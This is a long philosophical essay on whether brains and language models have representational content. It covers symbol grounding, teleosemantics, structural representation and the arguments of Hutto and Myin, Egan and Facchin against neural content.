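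If these arguments work, reference does not require a body. Having a body is also not enough, as in the case of SayCan, a robot that uses a language model to break spoken instructions into simple actions, which a separate system carries out. Nobody trained the language model further on whether the actions succeeded, so its states have the same functions as before. Engineers have trained some newer models to turn images and instructions directly into movements, which Coelho Mollo and Millière think may improve their grounding. In each case, grounding depends on the training history. A network that got the same connections by chance would be like Swampman, and Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that its states would have no content until further training gave them functions.

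### Grounding at second hand

Critics of this argument often say that any grounding a language model has belongs to the people who wrote its training text. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* that these models avoid the grounding problem without solving it. The model learns that people say "Paris is the capital of France", which is different from learning that Paris is the capital of France.

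Floridi and colleagues set this out formally. Let P_human(h) be the set of claims that an ideally well-informed person in situation h could draw from reliable human writing, and P_AI(h) the set of claims that a reader would draw from the model's answer. The model's answer is sound if

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

which means that human writing supports every claim in it. In their diagram, an arrow for experience connects people to the world, but no such arrow starts from the model. Only its readers connect its output to anything.

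Their definition of soundness compares claims with texts and treats truth separately. For example, they count a customer-service chatbot's correct answer to a programming question as a failure because the company's documents contained nothing on the subject. This is a useful measure of reliability, but it doesn't show that the model's internal states lack their own standard of accuracy, which Coelho Mollo and Millière claim training provides.

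Harnad's stronger objection is that people blind from birth can learn a great deal about colour from others, but they understand what they hear because they have grounded many other words in their own experience, which a language model has not. Coelho Mollo and Millière's uranium example therefore shows that much of a vocabulary can be grounded through other people, but leaves open whether all of it can. In a post on their article, they grant that depending completely on other people is a substantial difference from the biological case.

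If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, a language model's content isn't derived, because it doesn't depend on how anyone reads the output. But it isn't original either, because it depends on the thoughts of the people who wrote the training text. So language models could have content without helping us understand how content first arises, which is what we need to explain about the brain.

Floridi and colleagues also doubt that cameras or robotic bodies fully solve the problem, because a machine would still be processing digital representations of what its sensors detect. This part of their case is weak, because a brain receives only neural firing. If that doesn't stop an animal from representing a flower, digital signals don't stop a robot from doing so either.

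### When a matching structure is not enough

Some researchers have tried to answer the octopus argument by showing that the internal states of language models mirror the world. In one study, words for similar colours produced similar patterns of activity, so the relations among the patterns partly matched those among the colours. In another, researchers could read off the location of a place or the date of an event from a model's activity. Similar structures also appear in networks trained separately on different kinds of data. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes an algorithm that matched a vision network's categories to a language model's words without any examples of correct pairs. It classified 51.1 per cent of images correctly on a ten-category test, where guessing would have scored 10 per cent.

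Williams accepts that such matches exist but denies that they amount to representation. A structure can match many things by accident. It can also match the world only because it matches language, which itself reflects the world. A network that had learned only how people use "navy" and "turquoise" might still have states arranged like the colours. Ramidi and Scharp raise a related possibility, that separately trained networks agree because all their data came from humans living on Earth. The imaginary listener that took pitch for position raised a similar problem, since the pattern of matches could not determine what the pattern was about.

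For Williams, a match helps to give a state content only if the system exploits it. The system's processing must respond to the internal structure, and its success must depend on how well that structure matches the thing in question. There is some evidence that models meet the first requirement. One group of researchers found that when a model names a country's capital, it adds roughly the same vector whatever the country is. In simplified form,

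vector for Poland + (vector for Paris − vector for France) ≈ vector for Warsaw.

When the researchers added this vector themselves, the model often switched from a country to its capital, but the addition had no effect in 37 per cent of cases.

The second requirement raises the question of what counts as success. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but the news hasn't spread and people still write that the capital is Warsaw. A model that has learned only to predict text succeeds if it answers "Warsaw", because that is still the most likely next word. If people have also trained it to give true answers, "Warsaw" is an error. So two models could have the same internal states and give the same answer, but only one would be wrong.

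Williams proposes an experiment to test which match a model exploits. Researchers could change its internal states to fit either the real map of countries and capitals or the pattern of words in its training text. The two sometimes differ, since people probably mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra. Whichever change improved the model's performance more would show which structure it relies on. In an existing experiment, researchers shifted a model's activity away from a city's true location, and the model got worse at naming the city's country. But they made no comparison with patterns of words, and they scored the answers as true or false, although the model had learned only to predict text. As Williams says, it is therefore still an open question whether any particular match gives a model content about the world, though experiments could answer it.

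### What the training selected

In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees that referential grounding is the kind that matters, but argues that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved. A critic could doubt that teleosemantics applies to trained networks, because natural selection works through what is good or bad for the animal. The frog's ancestors had to eat, but a language model that represents Paris doesn't need anything from the city. Its engineers wanted the true answers, just as the owner of the soft-drink machine wants the quarters.

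This objection has some force, but it is hard to state in a way that excludes only machines. Dretske's bird acquired its representation of flies because reward strengthened a connection, and training a language model also strengthens connections that lead to reward. If the engineers died, the model's states would still have the history that shaped them, whereas the coin machine's content changed as soon as new owners used it differently. The critic needs to explain why a function must serve an organism's needs. Piccinini could do so, because he ties biological functions to an organism's goals.

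Selection by human judges raises a more specific problem. Suppose the judges compare 1,000 pairs of answers, and prefer the true answer in 900 cases and a popular falsehood in the other 100. A state that tracked the truth would earn 900 rewards, while one that tracked the judges' beliefs would earn all 1,000. This is the problem of the speck and the fly again. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply, as Millikan might, that the judges are usually right because of how the world is, so the truth explains most of the rewards. But in some areas the judges may be wrong more often than not, and training would then select for error.

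The problem is smaller when rewards depend on something other than human opinion. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, point to models that learn from their own answers after an independent check has removed the bad ones. For example, whether a computer program runs doesn't depend on what anyone believes about it. But these checks cover only some subjects, and they give a model more direct contact with programs than with dogs or uranium.

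### Active learning and machine learning

Othello-GPT's processing fits the researchers' interpretation of its states, whether or not those states have content. Training, rather than a programmer, adjusted both what the states responded to and what they caused, as the relief signal did in the imaginary kitten's brain. Piccinini accepts that networks without bodies can learn both together. If he is right that such networks lack original content, they are the reverse of the dog-and-cat program with a camera, whose letters were grounded but whose code didn't fit them.

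In 2022, he contrasted such machine learning with the active learning of animals. A typical artificial network of the time had no body, learned from data that people had collected, and received its feedback from outside. It stopped learning before anyone used it. Some of these differences have since narrowed.

Programs, like animals, can learn by acting. By 2022, programs had already mastered chess and Go by playing and learning from the results. Researchers now train language models in a similar way, by letting them act in a simulated environment and rewarding success. Training on text still differs from how an infant learns, because a bad prediction doesn't change which word comes next, while an infant who waves an arm changes what they see.

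The lack of a body is no longer a general difference either. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, that learn from images, language, joint positions and records of movement. Google DeepMind (November 2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, reported a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success. This kind of training can select states because they help to move real objects, so the robot reply now describes existing machines.

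Another result bears on whether a system must learn through its own body. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, Artificial Analysis (November 2026) tested general-purpose language models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes. So a system can guide a body fairly well without having grown up in it, whereas the carried kittens could not guide their own bodies well after 30 hours. This doesn't show that experience of acting is unnecessary, because the model could draw on what people have written about moving around and handling things. The test was also simulated, and even the best model often failed.

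Ma and Narayanan argue that an intelligent system needs grounding and interaction but no physical body. They imagine a language model that works on the internet, writes its own tools and learns which ways of earning money succeed. Their disagreement with Piccinini is partly about the word "embodiment", which they define as being present in physical space and he defines as a close two-way coupling between nervous system and body. Their imaginary system has no body, but it has a counterpart of that coupling, because each action changes the input it receives next. If this kind of feedback is what matters, a physical body may not be essential.

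Animals and language models largely differ in whether they learn continuously. Engineers usually fix a model's connections before they release it, so a robot that drops a part today will have the same connections tomorrow unless someone retrains it. But a language model can adapt to examples within a single conversation without changing its connections. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite evidence that some networks do this by carrying out something like a learning procedure in their activity. The model loses what it learned when the conversation ends, unless it or someone else keeps a record, whereas the electric fish's connections preserved a negative image through half an hour without commands.

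The contrast over value holds up best. People decide what a model is rewarded for, or train a second network to predict what they would prefer. An animal doesn't choose its signals of value either, but they concern its own condition. A cat that found injury pleasant would probably die. If an engineer reversed a robot's reward for packing car parts, the robot would learn to drop them, which would harm the factory rather than the robot. For a theory like Piccinini's, this difference could decide whether the robot's states have original content. It matters much less for coordination, because training can fit a network's processing to a reward from any source.

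## The case against content in the brain

Some philosophers deny that neural states have content, or deny that their content explains anything. If no neural state has content, then processing does not have to match any content, and the coordination problem, as Piccinini states it, disappears. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin think that simple animals act without content. Frances Egan thinks that theorists add content to explanations that already work without it. Marco Facchin thinks that nobody has found the kind of representation whose content could affect behaviour.

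### Responding to flies without representing them

In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), Hutto and Myin start from a point their opponents accept, that correlation is not content. A state with content has conditions of satisfaction, meaning that things must be a certain way for it to be correct.

Teleosemantics tries to explain content by adding biological function to correlation. Hutto and Myin reply that this explains only why an animal responds to certain things. Selection made frogs snap at flies, but it did not determine whether a frog takes its target to be a fly, food or a black dot. Hutto and Myin think that a state cannot be true or false of something unless it picks that thing out under some such description. They conclude that the frog's signal is directed at flies without representing them as anything. They call the task of explaining how content could arise from natural facts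 the *hard problem of content*. Their theory, *teleosemiotics*, keeps much of Millikan's account of selection without the claim that such states have content.

Hutto and Myin accept that people who use language have thoughts that are true or false, and they don't claim to have proved that other animals' brains lack content. Hutto describes the argument as conditional. If nobody can explain where content comes from, nobody can use the brain's supposed representations to rule out theories that do without them. As evidence that such theories could work, he and Myin cite robots that the engineer Rodney Brooks built in the 1980s, which seem to operate without representations.

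In the blog post *Radicalizing Enactivism?*, Piccinini objects that simple robots show little about more demanding abilities. Many animals hide food in thousands of places and find it again, and Piccinini says the only explanations we have of such abilities involve representations. Hutto and Myin answered in the comments, where Hutto wrote that the robots show only that cognition without content is possible. He expects researchers to extend explanations without content much further, but calls this a wager.

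Piccinini also suspects that the dispute is only about the word "representation". If Hutto and Myin won't apply it to the states that Dretske and Millikan describe, he offers to call those states "schmepresentations" and carry on as before. Hutto denies that the dispute is verbal, because he would be wrong about cognition if Dretske's theory did give neural states conditions of satisfaction.

Buckner asked what Dretske's theory lacks. Dretske equated content with a correlation that learning has recruited to control behaviour, not with correlation alone. Hutto answered that one signal carries many pieces of information, some contained in others. A signal that something is a square, for example, also carries the information that it is a rectangle, and Hutto saw no principled way to say which of the two the animal had learned to use. Buckner pointed out that under Dretske's rule the state represents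 the most specific information it carries, which here is that the thing is a square. The rule can't distinguish two properties that always occur together by a law of nature, but Buckner knew of no psychologist who needed to distinguish them.

Piccinini's best objection is that Hutto and Myin must also explain how content arises from natural facts, because they accept that linguistic thought has content. If their argument shows that content cannot arise this way, it rules out the content of language as well. They could answer that content begins when people correct one another's claims, but they would then have to explain how children with no contentful states learn to take part in this practice.

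Requiring a frog's signal to pick out its target under one exact description also seems too strict. When Sperry rotated a frog's eye, the frog struck in the opposite direction from the fly. Hutto and Myin can explain this from the frog's wiring, and add that the wiring no longer does what selection favoured it for. That explanation covers everything Millikan describes, but doesn't call the result a misrepresentation. In this case, at least, Piccinini's suspicion about the word seems justified.

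### Tides, keys and maps

Defenders of structural representations also argue that an internal model can match its target more or less closely, so it seems to be more or less accurate, and anything with a degree of accuracy has content. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto, in *Similarity-Based Cognition*, reject the step from matching to accuracy. Someone who knows that the tide changes with the moon's position can use the tide to make a claim about the moon. That claim may be false, but the tide itself is neither accurate nor inaccurate. Myin similarly argued in the exchange with Piccinini that if a match between brain and world helps an animal succeed, it does so whether or not it has content.

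Segundo-Ortin and Hutto also deny that detecting errors requires content. They imagine a device with a set of keys, only one of which opens a certain lock. When a key won't turn, the device tries the next. It detects and corrects a mismatch, yet no key is a false description of the lock.

This is a good objection to the view that a signal of failure is enough for content. It has less force against Buckner, who argues that animals predict several features of a thing and revise how they group things when some predictions fail. The fly's heading signal also differs from the keys because it keeps following the fly's turns in the dark, whereas the keys do nothing without a lock. But Segundo-Ortin and Hutto could say that this signal, too, only has a useful similarity to what it tracks.

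Defenders of neural content take their main biological example from the rat's place cells. In 2007, Johnson and Redish recorded from rats that had paused where a path divided. Cells that normally fire further along one branch fired in sequence, followed by cells for the other branch. In 2013, Pfeiffer and Foster let rats search for food in an arena with 36 marked locations. Before a rat set off for a remembered goal, its place cells fired in a sequence that predicted its route. Several philosophers conclude that the rat uses a map to plan its journey.

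Segundo-Ortin and Hutto reply that planning also requires some part of the brain to evaluate the possible routes and choose one. The experimenters had not found out where or how this happens. This criticism of the evidence is fair, and further experiments could answer it. But Segundo-Ortin and Hutto also require the brain to use place cells much as a person uses a paper map. A person reads a map by having thoughts about it, and a part of the brain that did the same would be a homunculus, which a theory of neural representation should not need.

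### Egan's adding mechanism

Egan accepts that brains contain representational vehicles and compute with them, but in *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025) she denies that the vehicles' content is part of the explanation.

Egan, in *Precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, uses the example of a physical system that can add. Suppose that two groups of neurons send signals to a third group, which always fires at the sum of their rates. We can pair each firing rate with a number by dividing it by 10. Rates of 20 and 30 impulses per second then stand for 2 and 3, and the third group fires at 50, which stands for 5. If I(v) is the number paired with vehicle v, then

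I(output) = I(first input) + I(second input).

This equation summarises how the mechanism works. Egan calls the numbers its *mathematical content*, but sees little point in asking whether the neurons really represent 2 and 3. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, explains that Egan compares the pairing of neurons with numbers to a measurement scale. We say a coin has a mass of seven grams without supposing that it has any special connection to the number 7.

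A mechanism like this might add the angle of an animal's eye to the angle of an object in its view to give the object's direction relative to the head. With other inputs, the same neurons might add two amounts of food. The mechanism would compute the same function in both cases, so Egan concludes that being about directions or food is not essential to it.

The function alone doesn't explain how the animal manages to face the object. Egan's theory therefore includes an *ecological component*, which consists of facts about the animal's normal surroundings and what its internal states correlate with there. Once we know that the two inputs vary with the two angles, we can see why adding them gives the right direction. Egan regards the statement that the output *represents* the object's direction as a *gloss*, an informal description that connects the theory to the ability we wanted to explain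 and lets us call some outputs mistakes.

Egan applies this to the frog's signal. A theorist interested in the frog's place in its ecosystem may say that the signal represents flies. One interested in how the frog survives may say it represents food, and one studying how the mechanism works may say it represents small dark moving things. On this view, Millikan and Neander have chosen different glosses for different purposes and don't disagree about a fact.

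Orlandi objects that this doesn't follow. Even if we can't say exactly what the signal represents, some answers are better than others, depending on how the mechanism works and where the animal lives. And a state may have a genuine meaning in one system even if the same kind of state would mean something else in another. An aneroid barometer, for example, can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge.

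This seems right. A theorist's purposes may decide between *fly* and *food*, but facts about frogs rule out *heron* whatever those purposes are. Egan can agree, because she accepts that objective facts help determine content. The remaining question is whether the facts that narrow the choice to three answers already amount to a somewhat vague content. Egan thinks they don't, because someone still has to choose among them.

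### Whether vehicles can be found without content

Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, argue that Egan can't treat vehicles as real and content as an extra. A brain produces a huge number of signals, and nothing marks which of them are vehicles. An experimenter looks for activity that correlates with something, such as the start of a cue, and provisionally takes the activity to represent it. Further work may change both the proposed vehicle and its proposed content. The experimenter may decide that the timing of impulses matters rather than their rate, or that the vehicle is a population of cells rather than one cell. Since experimenters need content to identify the vehicles, Mace and Roskies think it belongs in the theory. They suspect that Egan will have to be a realist about both vehicles and content or about neither.

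Egan, in *Author’s Reply to Mace and Roskies*, answers that the two have confused content with the facts that help determine it. If a cell fires when an edge appears, the causal relation between edge and cell is an essential part of the theory. Only the further claim that the cell represents the edge is gloss. A provisional gloss can help a scientist find the vehicle, but that doesn't make content an essential property of the vehicle. Egan adds that theorists want their theories to hold even in environments where the original gloss would not apply.

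Egan's reply seems to succeed, because what helps someone discover a thing need not be part of it. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, therefore looks for a case in which content does more than guide discovery. He accepts Egan's standard that content is explanatory only if scientists use it to distinguish kinds of neural states, and only if something other than their purposes determines it.

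His case is a study of monkeys' face cells by Chang and Tsao (2017). They marked landmarks on 200 photographs of faces and summarised how the faces varied with 50 numbers. Half of these described shape, such as the width of the face, and half described appearance, such as the texture of the skin. Each cell in effect multiplied each number by a weight and added the results:

response = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₅₀f₅₀,

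where f₁ to f₅₀ describe the face and w₁ to w₅₀ are the cell's weights.

Suppose a face were described by only two numbers, a shape value of 3 and an appearance value of 5. A cell with weights of 2 and 0 would give 6, and a cell with weights of 0 and 2 would give 10. Both cells do the same kind of sum, but one responds only to shape and the other only to appearance. Chang and Tsao found both kinds of cell. Each kind was more common in a different area, but each area contained some of both, so location did not separate them either. Heemskerk concludes that Chang and Tsao told the cells apart by their content.

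Heemskerk adds that a state's content should include only what the rest of the brain can decode from it. Chang and Tsao could work out quite accurately which face a monkey was seeing from the activity of about 200 cells, but the monkey's brain may not extract as much. If content included information that no other part of the brain could use, the content could change without affecting the animal. Under this restriction, a change in content should affect how well the monkey recognises faces or how it does so.

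This restriction makes claims about content easier to test, and it helps with Piccinini's view that content is a causal power. But Egan could answer Heemskerk as she answered Mace and Roskies. Her theory already includes facts about what cells' activity correlates with, such as the fact that one cell responds to shape and another to appearance. Heemskerk also acknowledges that researchers still need to test whether the monkey's brain decodes faces in this way. His example shows that neuroscientists must relate cells to faces to explain face recognition, which Egan doesn't deny, but it doesn't show that they need a further relation called content.

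### Looking for structural representations

In *Neural Representations Unobserved*, Facchin argues that if structural representations are parts of neural mechanisms, neuroscientists should be able to observe them like any other part. Facchin thinks none of the likely candidates qualifies.

One candidate is the firing of a single cell. This may signal that an edge is present, but no part of the firing seems to correspond to a part of the edge.

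In the part of the cortex that processes touch, neighbouring cells mostly respond to neighbouring parts of the body, so the area looks like a distorted map of the animal. But cells affect behaviour through their connections, regardless of where they are. If someone could rearrange the cells without changing any connections, the animal would presumably behave as before.

A draft of Facchin's *Neural Representations Unobserved* supports this with a 2016 experiment. Hartmann and colleagues fitted rats with infrared sensors that sent signals to the brain's touch area. In some rats, but not others, the connections followed the body map, so that a forward-facing sensor, for example, sent its signals to the part of the map for the head. All the rats eventually became good at telling infrared lights apart, although those with matching connections learned faster. The draft also cites evidence that,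 as young animals develop, more sites in the motor cortex come to control more than one limb, while the animals' movements improve. If behaviour depended on a neat match between map and body, movement should have got worse.

Another candidate is the set of all patterns of activity that a brain area can produce. Similar faces may produce similar patterns, so that the range of patterns mirrors the range of faces. But the area can produce only one pattern at a time. Facchin argues that the set therefore never exists all at once, so it can't be a component of a mechanism.

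Facchin seems right that the position of cells does not guide behaviour, but their connections may. In the fly's heading ring, connections determine how far the bump moves when the fly turns, so changing them would make the bump represent the wrong direction. In the draft, Facchin considers a similar reply about the rat's place cells, and answers that those cells also respond to things other than places, such as smells. This objection seems weaker for the fly, whose bump follows its heading closely. The ring also helps with the problem that only one pattern is active at a time. When one part of the ring is active, the rest is still there, like the rest of a compass dial, which helps determine what the needle indicates.

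Thomson and Piccinini, in *Neural Representations Observed* (2018), reach the opposite conclusion from Facchin's. They argue that neuroscientists routinely observe and manipulate neural representations, which are therefore as real as neurons. Drayson (2025), in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, sets out the criteria they use. A sensory signal is a representation if it carries information about something outside the nervous system, if a range of similar signals maps onto a range of similar external states, and if the animal uses these signals to guide its behaviour. The criteria for motor signals are similar, but these signals must bring about the states they correlate with.

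Thomson and Piccinini cite many cells that seem to qualify. Some cells in the retina, for example, respond to motion in a particular direction, and some in the prefrontal cortex keep firing after the stimulus that activated them has gone. When experimenters electrically stimulated monkey cells that respond to motion in one direction, the monkeys moved their eyes in that direction more often. When they damaged the part of the motor cortex that is active during reaching, the monkeys reached less accurately, in proportion to the amount of white matter removed.

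Facchin disagrees with Thomson and Piccinini less than the titles of the two articles suggest. Thomson and Piccinini look for a match between a range of signals and a range of things. Facchin accepts that such matches exist, but requires the match to hold between the parts of one vehicle and the parts of one target. Much of the dispute is therefore about how to define a structural representation rather than what the recordings show.

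Drayson objects that Thomson and Piccinini have not shown that anyone *observes* representations. An experimenter may observe a cell firing, but must then use a theory to decide whether the firing represents anything. Similarly, someone who sees puddles can infer that it has rained but has not seen the rain. Drayson agrees that the monkey experiments intervene directly on neurons, but concludes that they are at best evidence for theories that posit representations.

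Her point about observation is persuasive, but it doesn't make the evidence weak. The stimulation experiment goes beyond correlation by showing that the rest of the monkey's brain acts on these cells' firing. Pohl and colleagues (2026), in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience*, count this as one kind of evidence for representation, namely evidence that a neural response makes information available to other processes, such as those that produce movement. Someone could still accept the whole causal account and refuse to call the firing a representation.

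### What researchers mean by "representation"

Piccinini told Hutto that representation is too useful a notion for scientists to give up. Favela and Machery's *Precis of “Investigating the Concept of Representation”* discusses a survey of 736 psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers that tested how they use the word. Participants read about brains responding to stimuli and judged several descriptions of the brain activity, including that it represented the stimulus, was about it or carried information about it.

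The participants were unsure which kinds of brain activity involve representations, and they preferred causal descriptions that do not mention representation. Their answers differed little across the three disciplines. These results are further evidence against the consensus that Piccinini reports, and they fit Egan's view that scientists can describe what the brain does without appealing to content. But they don't show that there are no representations, because people can be unsure how to apply a word to something real.

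Favela and Machery consider three responses. Philosophers could propose a clearer concept, but scientists pay little attention to philosophical work on representation. Scientists could stop using the word "representation", but this seems unlikely because they use it so widely. The remaining option is to accept that the concept is imprecise, as other useful scientific concepts are. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, are sympathetic to this option. They quote a biologist who studies homology, another imprecise concept, and warns that defining a term too early can suggest precision where there is none.

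### Explaining the fit without content

A house cat flees from dogs and stalks mice, although its brain could have been wired to do the reverse. Even if none of the cat's neural states is about anything, we still need to explain why the states that dogs trigger lead to behaviour appropriate for dealing with dogs.

Hutto and Myin can answer it with most of the same history that Millikan and Dretske use. Selection and learning favour some responses over others. For example, a cat that stalked dogs would not survive long. Hutto and Myin hold that this history matches responses to the things that cause them, without processing also having to come to match a meaning. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto add that a brain may temporarily reorganise existing circuits so that their activity resembles whatever the animal is dealing with.

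Egan's ecological component explains why a computation works in the animal's environment. A fly can keep track of its heading by adding up its turns because each heading depends on the one before and on how far the fly has turned since. But this doesn't explain how the fly's brain came to perform the right computation. A ring with a gain of 0.9 would also add up turns, but less accurately. To explain why the gain is close to 1, Egan would need to add an account of learning or selection, which she could do without mentioning content.

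Facchin can say that learning and development adjust the connections between cells until the animal's responses suit its surroundings, whether or not the cells form a picture of those surroundings. For example, some of the rats with infrared sensors learned to use signals that arrived in the wrong parts of the body map. But the rats whose sensors matched the map learned faster, so the map's layout may make suitable responses easier to learn.
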